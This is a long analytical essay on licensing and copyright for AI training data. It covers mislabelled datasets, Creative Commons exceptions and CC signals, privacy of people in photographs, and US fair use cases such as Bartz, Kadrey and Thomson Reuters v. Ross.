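Two audits from 2026 show that the problem has continued. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,015 Hugging Face datasets with one of three permissive software licences. These licences require anyone who passes on the material to include the licence text and the copyright notice. Only 3.5% of the datasets included the full licence text, and only 2.3% included both the text and a copyright notice.

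Jewitt and colleagues argue that without these documents, it is unclear whether the user has permission. That may be too strict, since a publisher who chose the MIT label would have difficulty suing someone for relying on it. The missing notices are a more practical problem, because without a notice naming the person who claims to own the material, a user can't easily check whether that person was entitled to license it.

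A second audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced licence labels from datasets to the models trained on them and then to applications that use the models. It identified 232,270 such chains, 62.3% of which included at least one item with no declared licence. When a dataset had no declared licence, the model trained on it had one in 88.8% of chains. Where all three items had a label, permissive licences persisted from the dataset to the application 95.1% of the time, but no type of licence with stronger conditions persisted more than 7% of the time.

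The terms of Wukong, a collection of 100 million image-text pairs from the Chinese web, prohibit commercial use and adaptations. None of the 89 models that declare Wukong as training data carries such a restriction. Jewitt and colleagues also found 243 models trained on ImageNet, 208 of which have a definite licence. ImageNet's terms allow only non-commercial research and education, as Lee and Pak note, but Jewitt and colleagues class it as having no declared licence because they rely on licence labels.

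Jewitt and colleagues call these changes "license laundering", but changing the licence is not always wrong. If a model is not an adaptation of its training data, its developer may be free to choose a different licence. The audit also covers only popular models whose developers named their training data, and developers do this for just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face. Still, it shows that a model's licence reveals very little about the images used to train it.

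### Relabelled copies of WebVid, CC3M and COCO

Some of the datasets covered here also circulate under labels that their makers did not choose.

| Dataset and where the label appears | Label | Terms from the dataset's makers |
|---|---|---|
| WebVid, copy by TempoFunk on Hugging Face | AGPL-3.0 | Non-commercial research for 12 months |
| WebVid, copy by UVA Computer Vision Lab on Hugging Face | MIT | Non-commercial research for 12 months |
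| Conceptual Captions, copy on the data platform Baselight | CC0, "No Copyright" | Use for any purpose, without a waiver of copyright |
| COCO, in a research paper's list of licences | CC BY 4.0 | CC BY 4.0 for the annotations only |

AGPL-3.0 and MIT are software licences, and both allow commercial use. The README file in TempoFunk's copy of WebVid is 26 bytes long and contains only the licence label. The one in UVA Computer Vision Lab's copy is 24 bytes long. Neither file mentions Bain's team, Shutterstock or the original terms. AGPL-3.0 is a particularly odd choice because it requires people who modify a program and offer it over a network to share its source code, and a list of video clips has none. The uploaders may have picked a familiar licence from a menu.

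Baselight's *Web-Harvested Image and Caption Dataset* appears to be a copy of Conceptual Captions (CC3M), since the description, the file structure and the figure of 3.3 million training images all match. However, the page gives about 100,000 validation images, whereas Google released 15,840. The dataset came from a user of the data platform Kaggle, who credited a copy on Hugging Face. The CC0 label does little harm to someone who wants only the captions and image addresses, because Google allows any use of them. But the page describes the dataset as a collection of images and states that there is "No Copyright", which could mislead a reasonable reader into concluding that 3.3 million photographs are in the public domain.

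*Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues, 2025) used COCO's captions as prompts and its photographs as a standard for judging generated images. Its list of licences gives only "CC BY 4.0" for COCO, which covers the captions but not the photographs. Lee and Pak list Flickr's terms for the images, which is closer to what the COCO consortium wrote but still leaves out each photographer's own licence. Gesny and colleagues also give CC BY 4.0 for MIRFLICKR, a Flickr collection that is older than version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences. These mistakes probably didn't matter for their own academic research, but a company that relied on the list could build a product using thousands of photographs licensed only for non-commercial use.

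Descriptions of YFCC100M, the Flickr collection behind CommonCanvas, also oversimplified its licences. According to Harvey, its makers called it "free and legal to use", and a computing journal then called it "free and legal for all". Many of the photographs, however, have non-commercial or no-derivatives licences. FairFace, a collection of 108,501 faces drawn mostly from YFCC100M, has no record of the photographers' licences, so its users can't filter the pictures as Gokaslan and colleagues did.

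### Why a wrong label gives its user no rights

In a licence, the owner of a right promises not to enforce it if certain conditions are met. The owner makes no such promise when someone else attaches a licence label. An MIT label on a copy of WebVid therefore doesn't give a company permission from Bain's team to use the list commercially, or from the videographers to use the clips. A CC0 label waives only the rights of the person who applied it, and the person who uploaded Conceptual Captions to Kaggle probably had none to waive.

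This is true no matter how many people have copied the label. Jewitt and colleagues point out that Books3, a text dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT licence. Nobody who downloaded it gained any rights in the books. A label that is too strict is just as ineffective, so TempoFunk can't use AGPL-3.0 to impose conditions on clips that belong to Shutterstock's contributors.

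Relabelling can still change the user's position under contract law. Someone who downloaded WebVid from its original page may have agreed to TERMS.md, including the ban on disparaging the content. Someone who finds the relabelled copy and has never seen those terms is probably not bound by them, but copyright still applies.

The user is also unlikely to recover any losses from whoever applied the label. The MIT licence excludes any guarantee that the material is free of other people's rights, and CC BY 4.0 has a similar disclaimer. A person who applies CC0 disclaims responsibility for clearing other people's rights. A company that trains on mislabelled pictures therefore bears the cost of the mistake, unless it has a separate agreement with the supplier.

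### Uploaders who do not own the picture

Suppose Reyl's neighbour copies her heron photograph from her website and posts it on Flickr under an attribution licence. A dataset's compiler finds it there and correctly records the licence Flickr displays. A careful company then filters the dataset, keeps the photograph and credits the neighbour. The compiler and the company have both followed the written terms, but the company has no permission from Reyl.

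This is a serious problem for the first view, because filtering by licence works only if the uploaders told the truth. The licences also offer little protection, because Creative Commons dropped a guarantee after version 1.0 that the person granting the licence had the necessary rights. COCO's photographs carry version 2.0 licences, which lack this guarantee. Many false licences are probably honest mistakes. People post pictures that a friend took of them, or that they made for an employer, without realising that someone else owns the copyright.

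Nobody has measured how common this is in the datasets discussed here. Lee and colleagues assume that whoever places a picture on a page has respected the copyright. That is reasonable for a photographer's own website but much less so for a site like Pinterest, where people often post pictures they found elsewhere. Hong and colleagues avoid the assumption by distinguishing the owner of a picture from its uploader, the website that hosts it and the person it shows. These may be four different parties, and only the owner can license the copyright.

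### People in the photographs

Even the owner's permission may not be enough if the photograph shows a person. If a photographer takes a picture of a man on his narrowboat, she owns the copyright and can license the picture to anyone, but she can't waive his right to privacy or his right to control the commercial use of his likeness. The Creative Commons 4.0 licences don't cover other people's privacy or publicity rights.

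In 2007, Virgin Mobile's Australian business took a photograph of a teenager from Texas off Flickr and used it in an advertisement. The photographer had posted it under an attribution licence that allowed commercial use, but neither the girl nor her parents had agreed to this use. Her family sued in *Chang v. Virgin Mobile*. In 2009 a Texas court dismissed the case because it had no jurisdiction over the Australian company, so it never decided whether the advertisement had violated her rights.

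Training datasets raise this problem on a much larger scale. Harvey counted 59,144 photographs with people in COCO alone. IBM built a collection of about a million faces from Creative Commons photographs on Flickr and faced a class action over it. An Illinois law restricts how companies collect and profit from biometric data, such as measurements of a face. A photographer's licence is no defence to a claim under that law.

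Harvey argues that attribution makes things worse, because a dataset that credits its sources attaches real names to faces. This is true of self-portraits and many family pictures, but attribution normally names the photographer, not the person pictured. Leaving out the credits would not protect the people shown, since software can often identify them from their faces.

CommonPool's makers tried to reduce the risk by blurring faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring software missed at least 100 million faces. Removing pictures on request also has limits. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, a member of LAION replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. The person in a picture often can't demand its removal under copyright law, because the copyright belongs to whoever took it.

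## Third view: no permission is needed where copyright law has an exception

People who hold the third view agree that only Reyl can license her heron photograph, but they argue that a company doesn't need a licence for something the law already allows. If a copyright exception covers training, it doesn't matter whether she chose a non-commercial licence, an attribution licence or no licence.

### The clause on exceptions

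Creative Commons wrote this view into its licences. Under Section 2(a)(2) of version 4.0, the licence "does not apply" where an exception covers the use, so the user does not have to follow its conditions. This includes fair use, fair dealing (a narrower rule in Britain, India and some other countries) and every other exception. Section 8(a) adds that the licence must not be read as restricting any use that would be lawful without it.

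The two clauses also defeat any claim by Reyl that a company relying on an exception agreed to the licence as a contract when it downloaded her picture. The licence begins by stating that anyone who exercises the licensed rights accepts its terms, but a company that relies on an exception is using a freedom it already had. Version 2.0, which covers COCO's photographs, has a similar clause.

Suppose a company trains a paid image generator on Reyl's photograph, which she offers for non-commercial use only. If an exception covers the copying, the company does not have to credit her or consider whether its model is an adaptation. Otherwise, the company infringes her copyright from the first download. Her licence would matter only if the company's purpose were non-commercial.

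### What Creative Commons advises

Creative Commons announced a primer on AI training in May 2025. One part analyses when the law requires developers to follow its licences. Another is for developers who want to follow them even where the law may not require it. Creative Commons warns that this part will probably lead to "overcompliance" because it assumes the strictest interpretation of the law.

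| Condition | Advice for cautious developers |
|---|---|
| Non-commercial | Avoid commercial gain at every stage, from copying the data to sharing the model |
| Attribution | Link to the source of the dataset; if the system looks up particular works to answer a prompt, credit those works too |
| Share-alike | Put any publicly shared model or output under the same licence |
| No derivatives | Leave the work out of the training data |

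The advice is strictest relative to the law for the no-derivatives condition. A cautious developer leaves out photographs with that condition, although on Creative Commons' own analysis it could train on them in private. For the non-commercial condition, the advice is only slightly stricter than the licence. A company with a commercial purpose can't meet that condition by adding credits or keeping its model private, so it has the most to gain from an exception.

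Creative Commons reviewed its advice on choosing a licence in 2026. *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, announced on September 3, concluded that the advice still held. Creative Commons recommends the most flexible licence that meets the owner's goals. For an owner who wants no AI use at all, *CC License Guidance* says the only guarantee is not to share the work.

Creative Commons has become a little more cautious in how it describes the law. In May 2025 it wrote that copyright often permits AI training. In April 2026 it wrote in *Update on CC Signals* that its licence conditions do not apply to training in many cases but might in others.

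### Why an exception should cover training

The main argument is that training takes from a photograph only what nobody owns. In *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026), Creative Commons argues that models identify facts, ideas, general patterns and statistical relationships, including how words relate to images, and that copyright protects none of these. The makers of Star Wars can stop others from selling another version of it, but they don't own the idea of people fighting in space. Similarly, Reyl owns her picture but not the fact that herons have long legs and grey wings.

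This argument has two problems. It is a reason to excuse the copying but doesn't show that none took place, because a company has to copy the whole photograph to extract the patterns. An image generator also learns about lighting, framing and composition, the choices that make a photograph original. Copyright protects those choices only as they appear in a particular picture, so the argument holds if the model learns how photographers generally light birds, but not if it can reproduce Reyl's photograph.

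AI companies also cite the scale of the data. David Holz, the founder of Midjourney, told Forbes in 2022 that there was no real way to collect a hundred million images and know where they came from, and that no registry of owners existed. OpenAI told a House of Lords committee that nobody could train today's leading models without copyrighted material.

Difficulty in finding an owner doesn't by itself make copying lawful. At most, it gives a court or legislature a reason to recognise an exception, because otherwise the work couldn't be used at all. The compilers also cause part of the difficulty themselves by discarding the address of the page where each picture appeared. The argument is weaker for images than it was in 2022, because CommonCanvas has shown that a developer can train a reasonable model on openly licensed photographs.

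A licence can't take away a freedom the law grants. If Reyl wrote on her website that critics may not reproduce her photograph in a review, a critic whose review was fair use could still reproduce it. Manson (2025), a librarian at Rosalind Franklin University, applies this reasoning to AI, writing that using copyrighted works in language models "is considered a fair use", so a Creative Commons licence can't restrict it. The conclusion follows, but the premise is too confident, because American courts are still deciding the question case by case. The University of Aberdeen answers "Maybe" when asked whether developers may train language models on Creative Commons works without specific permission. It says most AI companies and some legal experts believe exceptions cover such training. Stability AI took that position in its 2023 comments to the U.S. Copyright Office.

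LAION made this argument in court when Kneschke sued over his photograph. According to Lewis Silkin's *How to opt out your images from use in AI training*, LAION did not dispute that it had copied the picture temporarily, but relied on German exceptions, including those for text and data mining. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled in its favour in 2024. Although the case was about compiling a dataset, not training a model, the digital-rights group Open Future welcomed the decision in *LAION vs Kneschke* as confirmation that the European exceptions cover the use of copyrighted works in training generative models. Open Future also saw a benefit for transparency, presumably because anyone can inspect a public index but not a company's private collection.

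### Countries, commercial use and contracts

An exception may cover a company's training in one country but not in another. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, a presentation for Creative Commons (Hollich, 2026), lists one American ruling that training was fair use, another that it was not, and an Indian outcome that it was fair dealing. The American ruling against fair use concerned a legal search tool, so it may have little bearing on image generators. Still, a developer can't assume that an exception covers its model without looking at where it copied the pictures and why. How it got them can matter too, for instance if it used a pirated dataset or bypassed a paywall.

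This view helps commercial developers least, because many countries limit their exceptions to scientific or non-commercial uses. The British exception that WebVid's compilers relied on has such a limit. A university that meets its conditions can ignore the non-commercial clause in Reyl's licence, but only because the law already imposes a similar limit. Neither the exception nor her licence covers a company that trains a paid service in Britain.

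The Hamburg ruling is a weak precedent for companies for the same reason. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the court relied on an exception for non-commercial scientific research and noted that LAION had released its dataset for free. Companies' later use of the dataset did not count against LAION. Miriam Ballhausen, a partner at Bird & Bird, told Law360 that other cases could easily end differently because not every defendant can rely on the research exception. Europe has a broader exception that companies can use, but owners can exclude their works from it by reserving their rights. Where no other exception is available, a company may therefore need permission if the owner has reserved those rights in writing.

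Even where a copyright exception applies, a contract may still restrict use. The Creative Commons licences include the clause on exceptions, but other terms may have no equivalent. A researcher who receives videos from LAION's BVD-RAW promises to use them only for academic and non-commercial research. An exception might free the researcher from the uploaders' claims, but it doesn't obviously cancel the promise to LAION. Some laws override contract terms that conflict with particular exceptions, so whether the promise still binds the researcher again depends on the country.

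### Owners who could not foresee the use

Many people chose non-commercial licences long before image generators existed, perhaps to help teachers and hobbyists while keeping companies out. BCcampus, a Canadian organisation that supports open education, points out that they may not have anticipated their work being used to train generative models. If the third view is right, their choice of licence gives them no say over this use. Removing the licence wouldn't help either, because the licence is irrevocable for people who already have the work, and an exception applies whether or not the work is licensed.

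This objection is about fairness, and it doesn't show that the third view is wrong about the law. Copyright has never given owners control over every use, and the licences have never restricted uses that an exception allows. But Anna Tumadóttir, who leads Creative Commons, the organisation that wrote the licences, accepts in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026) that exceptions can leave people who share openly with few ways to set conditions. When IBM's collection of Flickr faces became news in 2019, Creative Commons responded that "copyright is not a good tool to protect individual privacy", and Tumadóttir still agrees.

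Some owners and publishers have responded by restricting access. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large scientific publisher, now recommends CC BY-NC-ND, the most restrictive of the six licences, according to Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026). If an exception covers training, this licence does not stop AI companies from training on a work, but it still stops translators from publishing a translation without separate permission.

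### CC signals

In June 2025, Creative Commons proposed a different response, CC signals, which would let owners state what they expect from AI developers, including where copyright law does not address the use or does not apply. The proposal was meant for people who want to keep sharing on some terms. *Why CC Signals* (2025) explains that those who want to exclude machines altogether could use other opt-outs.

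An owner could apply up to two of the four signals in the first draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Creative Commons introduces CC Signals framework for AI data use* (2025). One was a request for credit, which meant that the developer would at a minimum cite the training dataset, and a chatbot would also cite and link to anything it consulted for an answer. With the other three, the owner could request support for whoever maintains the material, a contribution to the wider community, or an open model. The signals were not legally binding. Sarah Hinchliff Pearson, Creative Commons' general counsel, conceded that "A single preference, uniquely expressed, is inconsequential in the machine age", but hoped that many people acting together would have more influence.

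Creative Commons reported in April 2026 that feedback on CC signals had been consistent: "preference signals without enforcement do not meaningfully shift power." A company that ignores Reyl's non-commercial licence because an exception applies has even less reason to follow a request with no legal force. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Seven Questions about CC Signals* raised the further problem that one existing licence already permits reuse for any purpose and owners can't revoke it. This is presumably CC BY, which requires credit but otherwise leaves little for a signal to restrict.

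Creative Commons considered adding AI conditions to its licences and decided against it. The licences deal only with copyright and related rights, and people rely on each one meaning the same thing everywhere. Creative Commons also found a disagreement within the open movement that it may not be able to resolve. Some members see any attempt to control uses outside copyright as a betrayal, while others consider it essential.

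By May 2026, Creative Commons wanted to make credit a requirement, at least for systems that retrieve identifiable sources. In the first draft it had been a preference. Creative Commons also supported opt-outs that leave room for research and preservation, and began work on a tool that would let libraries, archives and similar organisations set conditions for access to their collections. Some experts at a workshop in London opposed the move to enforceable tools. Creative Commons' *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals* also records a concern that new tools could satisfy creators at the public's expense. Creative Commons decided to start with a small group of collections.

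CC signals has since become a standard contract for organisations that offer bulk access to their collections, for example through dataset downloads. In *Advancing CC Signals* (2026), Creative Commons plans a public test version for early 2027, which it had first planned for November 2025. Representatives of the Wikimedia Foundation, the Munch Museum and other organisations helped to refine the contract in Chicago in November 2026.

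A contract can be enforced even where a copyright exception applies, at least in some countries. It could also cover pictures whose copyright has expired, such as most of Edvard Munch's paintings. Part of the open movement rejects that kind of control. But a contract binds only the developers who sign it. A company that hasn't signed could still collect the same pictures from public web pages or from an index such as LAION-5B, although the organisation's own download might be faster and more complete.

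Creative Commons has also made its plans for crediting sources more modest. In May, it blamed the lack of attribution in language models on their developers' design choices. By November, it accepted that nobody can generally trace a generated response to a particular training source. It now proposes SourceConnection, which Hollich describes as a way to make connections to sources more transparent. This might tell users which museum's collection a developer used, but probably not which photographer's picture influenced an image.

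Individual photographers will have to wait longer for a tool they can use themselves. Reyl has a website but offers no bulk download, so the contract can help her only if an organisation that hosts her photographs adopts it.

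## Whether training is fair use in the United States

A company that trains on Reyl's heron photograph in the United States without permission would rely on fair use, an exception that Congress wrote into the Copyright Act in 1976. The Act does not list every use the exception covers, so courts decide case by case, and the company has to prove that its use is fair.

Courts weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair. The first is the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it. The second is the nature of the work, since creative works get stronger protection than factual ones. The third is how much of the work the company copied, compared with what its purpose required. The fourth is the effect on the market, meaning what the owner can earn from the work. Purpose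 and market effect usually matter most.

No American court appears to have applied these factors to an image generator yet. Of the three closest rulings, two concern books and language models, and one concerns a legal search tool.

### Bartz and Kadrey

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. The company had bought millions of printed books and scanned them, and had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. Alsup held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic destroyed, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy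 claims for $1.5 billion, so no appeals court reviewed his reasoning on training.

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued because Meta downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria also found the training highly transformative, and testers could not get Llama to reproduce more than 50 words of any of the books. But he wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, and that Meta won because these authors had made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence.

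The judges disagreed about how to treat competition from a model's output. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well will lead to more competing books. Chhabria thought this a poor comparison, because one person with a language model can produce countless books in a fraction of the time. He used the term market dilution for the harm that occurs when a model's outputs together reduce sales of an author's book, even though none of them copies it. He expected market dilution to decide many future cases.

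The judges did agree that authors can't count the fees they might have charged for training licences as lost income. Chhabria considered that argument circular, because any fair use would cost the owner a fee if the law required a licence for it.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first appeals court to rule on AI training rejected fair use on September 29, 2026, in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors summarize the points of law in court decisions in short headnotes. Ross built a rival search engine that answered legal questions with passages from about ten million public-domain decisions. Ross trained it on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor, each with a question and four to six passages graded by how well they answered it. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes. The ruling covers 2,243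 headnotes that the memos followed so closely that no reasonable juror could have doubted the copying.

Writing for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had argued that its customers never saw Westlaw's headnotes because it used them only for training. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the court accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference but found the use "minimally transformative at best". Ross used the headnotes to build a product that served the same purpose they served on Westlaw, helping people find the law.

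Ross also pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026) reports that the court treated each headnote as a complete work. Ross could have written its questions from the court decisions, but used the headnotes because that was quicker. The court answered that "ease is not a justification for copying." On the market factor, Ross had advertised itself as a replacement for Westlaw at a similar price, and some law firms had switched.

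The trial judge, Bibas (2025), had revised his 2023 opinion and ruled against Ross. He counted the amount factor in Ross's favour, according to the law firm Klehr's *In a first of its kind ruling a Delaware federal court rejects*, so the appeals court was stricter than he had been.

| Factor | Bartz (training only) | Kadrey | Ross (on appeal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For Anthropic | For Meta | For Thomson Reuters |
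| Nature | For the authors | For the authors | Slightly for Ross |
| Amount | For Anthropic | For Meta | For Thomson Reuters |
| Market | For Anthropic | For Meta, because the authors lacked evidence | For Thomson Reuters |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was not generative, since it only returned existing text. Lawyers nevertheless expect other parties to test the court's reasoning in pending AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, stated its opinion in the title of a post by Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use and argues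 that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways.

The ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the Virgin Islands. The main image cases are in California, where judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it. The ruling may not be final, because Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the three judges "asked the wrong question" at every turn, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. Ross has also said it intends to go to the Supreme Court, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026).

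### A paid image generator trained on CC3M

Suppose a company downloads the pictures listed in CC3M, including Reyl's heron, and trains an image generator that it sells by subscription. Google's terms let the company use the captions, so the dispute is only about the pictures.

The company's purpose is commercial, which counts against it, but the use may also be transformative. The U.S. Copyright Office wrote that training a general-purpose model on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025). CC3M fits that description fairly well because its pictures come from a huge range of websites.

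However, the U.S. Copyright Office rejects two arguments companies often make for this conclusion. The first is that training doesn't use a work's expressive content. The Office replies that developers choose attractive pictures because they lead to attractive output. A developer who only wanted to depict the physical world could train on footage from street-view cars and security cameras. Google filtered CC3M mainly for pictures that matched their captions, not for beauty, which may help the company a little. The second argument is that a model learns as a person does. The Office replies that a student can't copy a whole library for private study, and that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they see.

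The owner would probably also cite the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith. Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Court held that the purpose factor favoured Goldsmith because her photograph and the licensed portrait both served to illustrate magazine stories about Prince. If customers use the generator to illustrate articles, its purpose similarly overlaps with that of a photo library. The court in Ross also judged purpose by what the finished product was for, rather than by the training alone. The company could improve its position with filters that stop the generator from imitating protected pictures, since the Office considers training more transformative where such limits work.

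The nature of the copyrighted work slightly favours the owners, because most photographs are creative, but this factor rarely decides a case. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both counted it in the authors' favour and still found that the training was fair use. In the Ross case, the court found that the factor favoured Ross but rejected its fair use defence.

On the amount used, the company copied every picture in full. Courts accept this when a transformative purpose requires it, as an appeals court did in 2015 when it allowed Google to scan whole books for a search engine. Training requires whole pictures because a model can't learn what a heron looks like from one corner of a photograph. But owners can now cite the Ross ruling to argue that the company didn't need these particular photographs. Since CommonCanvas did reasonably well with openly licensed pictures, the company may have used CC3M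 only because it was easier. The company could reply that CommonCanvas had weaknesses, and that the argument succeeded against Ross partly because Ross had no transformative purpose.

The market factor is the hardest to predict because it covers three kinds of harm. The simplest occurs when a generated picture copies Reyl's heron photograph closely enough to replace it, which should be rare unless the model has memorised the photograph.

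Another possible market harm is the loss of licence fees for training. Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to count these fees, but the Copyright Office would count them wherever licences are available or likely to be feasible, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Licences for pictures are clearly available, since Shutterstock sells them. Under the Office's approach, every licensing deal between an AI company and an agency strengthens the case against companies that don't pay.

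The third is market dilution, which may be easier to prove for stock photographs than for novels. A charity that needs a picture of a heron for a leaflet may not care who took it, whereas a reader who wants a particular author's memoir won't accept a generated one. Chhabria would still require evidence, such as a fall in sales of wildlife photographs because buyers used generated ones instead. A stock agency could show this from its records, but Reyl, who may never have sold the picture, probably could not.

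The company would therefore have a good chance against Reyl if a court followed either California ruling. In a case against an agency with detailed sales figures, the outcome could depend on which judge's view of dilution the court followed.

### Research datasets in commercial products

CC3M has no "research only" label, and if Google had added one, it would change little in the fair use analysis. A court judges the purpose of what the company that trained the model actually did, and selling a generator is commercial even if the dataset is labelled for research only. At most, Google might have a contract claim against that company.

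Ignoring a compiler's label could count as evidence of bad faith. Brinsa describes a footnote in the Ross opinion about the company's attempts to get into Westlaw, including with an investor's login after Ross had learned that this broke Westlaw's terms. The court wrote that, to whatever extent good faith still matters, this counted against Ross. But in a 1994 case about a rap parody, the Supreme Court said that someone who is refused permission can still make a fair use. Ignoring a label seems closer to the parody case, because the company deceives nobody and the pictures are on public websites.

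If Reyl herself granted a non-commercial licence, fair use would still override it. But she could cite the licence as modest evidence on the market factor, since it shows that she reserves commercial uses, perhaps to sell them.

The U.S. Copyright Office discusses datasets that pass from research to commercial use as part of its analysis of commerciality. Several organisations had complained to it about the data laundering that Baio described. The Copyright Alliance defines data laundering as an arrangement in which the company that later uses the dataset or model also funds it. Commenters disagreed about whether commercial funding should matter. An association of intellectual property lawyers said the source of funding plays no meaningful role in fair use today.

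The US Copyright Office examines each act separately. One organisation may create the dataset, another copy it for training and a third distribute the weights, and any of these uses may be commercial. Where a transfer between organisations might hide a commercial benefit, the Office considers their financial relationships relevant. It doesn't decide whether a use is commercial solely by whether the user is a non-profit or a company.

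Under the Copyright Office's test, LAION-5B warrants more scrutiny than CC3M. Stability AI sponsored LAION-5B and then trained its model on part of it, which is the kind of relationship the Office has in mind. A company that uses CC3M today probably has no such link with Google's researchers. That company's own use is commercial either way, so the test matters more for LAION, which would want a court to treat its copying as research.

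The Office writes that when a company trains a model with a new technique, publishes a paper and perhaps gives away the weights, any profit might be too remote to make the copying commercial. But the use may be commercial if the company also puts the model into its own paid products or charges large customers for a licence. Meta's training for its Make-A-Video paper might therefore have counted as non-commercial in 2022, although a later product built on the same model would not.

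The Office also says that knowingly using a dataset of pirated or illegally accessed works should weigh against fair use, but not decide the question on its own. This is a smaller risk for CC3M than it was for Anthropic's library, because most of CC3M's pictures came from ordinary public pages. Baker McKenzie's *Third Copyright Report on AI Explores Generative AI Training* says the Office considers non-commercial research likely to be fair use if it can't reproduce the works in its output. Copying from pirated sources, or producing output that can substitute for the originals, is unlikely to be fair use. A paid generator trained on CC3M falls somewhere between these cases.

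### The image cases

*Andersen v. Stability AI* is the oldest of the large image cases. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023. Runway was later added as a defendant, and more artists joined as plaintiffs. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed the main copyright claims to continue. He did not rule on fair use, because at that stage a judge asks only whether the claims would succeed if the artists' allegations were true.

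Getty Images sued Stability AI in Delaware in February 2023, alleging that Stability had copied more than 12 million Getty photographs with their captions and metadata. The parties spent over two years arguing about whether the Delaware court had jurisdiction. Getty dropped that case in August 2025 and filed a new one in California. Getty's claim is stronger on the market factor than Reyl's would be, because its business is licensing pictures.

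Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. The studios object to the training and to the generator's pictures of characters such as Darth Vader. On September 29, 2026, a magistrate judge approved arrangements for giving them a full copy of the training data, something few copyright owners have obtained. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) summarises the terms. Midjourney must copy all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and its video model, to cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. The copy must include captions, metadata and any embeddings Midjourney has kept. A named person must swear that nothing is missing, and the studios may question that person.

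This partly answers Baio's complaint that companies can avoid accountability by using other people's datasets, since the studios will see exactly which pictures Midjourney used and possibly where they came from. It does not help Reyl, because only the studios' lawyers and experts control the files. The order concerns evidence and does not decide whether the training was fair. Midjourney had also asked the court in July 2026 to reject the claim that it contributes to its users' infringement, and that request was still pending when the magistrate judge signed the order.

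The case closest to the CC3M example is *EVOX Productions v. Stability AI*. EVOX, which photographs cars and licenses the pictures, sued Stability AI, Runway, Hugging Face and DeviantArt in July 2026 over about 104,000 photographs that it says were in the LAION datasets used to train Stable Diffusion. Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked the court on October 12 to dismiss the claims against them, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

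Stability argues that training a general-purpose image model is fair use as a matter of law. That argument is hard to win this early in the case, because the judge has to accept EVOX's version of the facts, and the market factor in particular depends on evidence that nobody has gathered yet. Stability also argues that EVOX is trying to own a "look" of white backgrounds, standard camera heights and even lighting, which copyright doesn't protect. This answers the claim about generated pictures better than the claim about training, since Stability's model could have learned that look only from complete copies of photographs. Runway and DeviantArt add that they did not train the model.

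Stability also argues that EVOX sued too late, because copyright owners have three years to sue and Stable Diffusion and the LAION datasets were public by October 2022. EVOX could reply that the three years start only when an owner discovers the copying, or should have discovered it. If Stability is right, many owners may already have lost their claims over the first image generators, whether or not the training was fair use. The argument would not help a company that trains a new model on CC3M today, because each new infringement starts its own three-year period. The court has scheduled a hearing for January 11, 2027.

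Fair use may not be a defence in the YouTube creators' cases, which concern how developers got past the site's barriers to downloading.

### Removing credit lines

American law gives most photographers no general right to a credit. The closest protection is section 1202 of the Copyright Act, added in 1998, which forbids removing or altering "copyright management information" in certain circumstances. The term covers the title, the names of the author and owner, the terms of use, and symbols or links that refer to any of these. Reyl's name beside her heron photograph and a notice of her Creative Commons licence would both count. Courts can award between $2,500 and $25,000 per violation, and most courts don't require the copyright to be registered. For photographers who never registered, a section 1202 claim could be worth more than an ordinary infringement claim.

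Information of this kind disappears at several points between the web page and the model. Google's software would have removed Reyl's name when it rewrote a CC3M caption that credited her, and the index leaves out the page where she stated her licence. A company may then delete the copyright field in the file's metadata when it resizes the picture, or crop out a signature.

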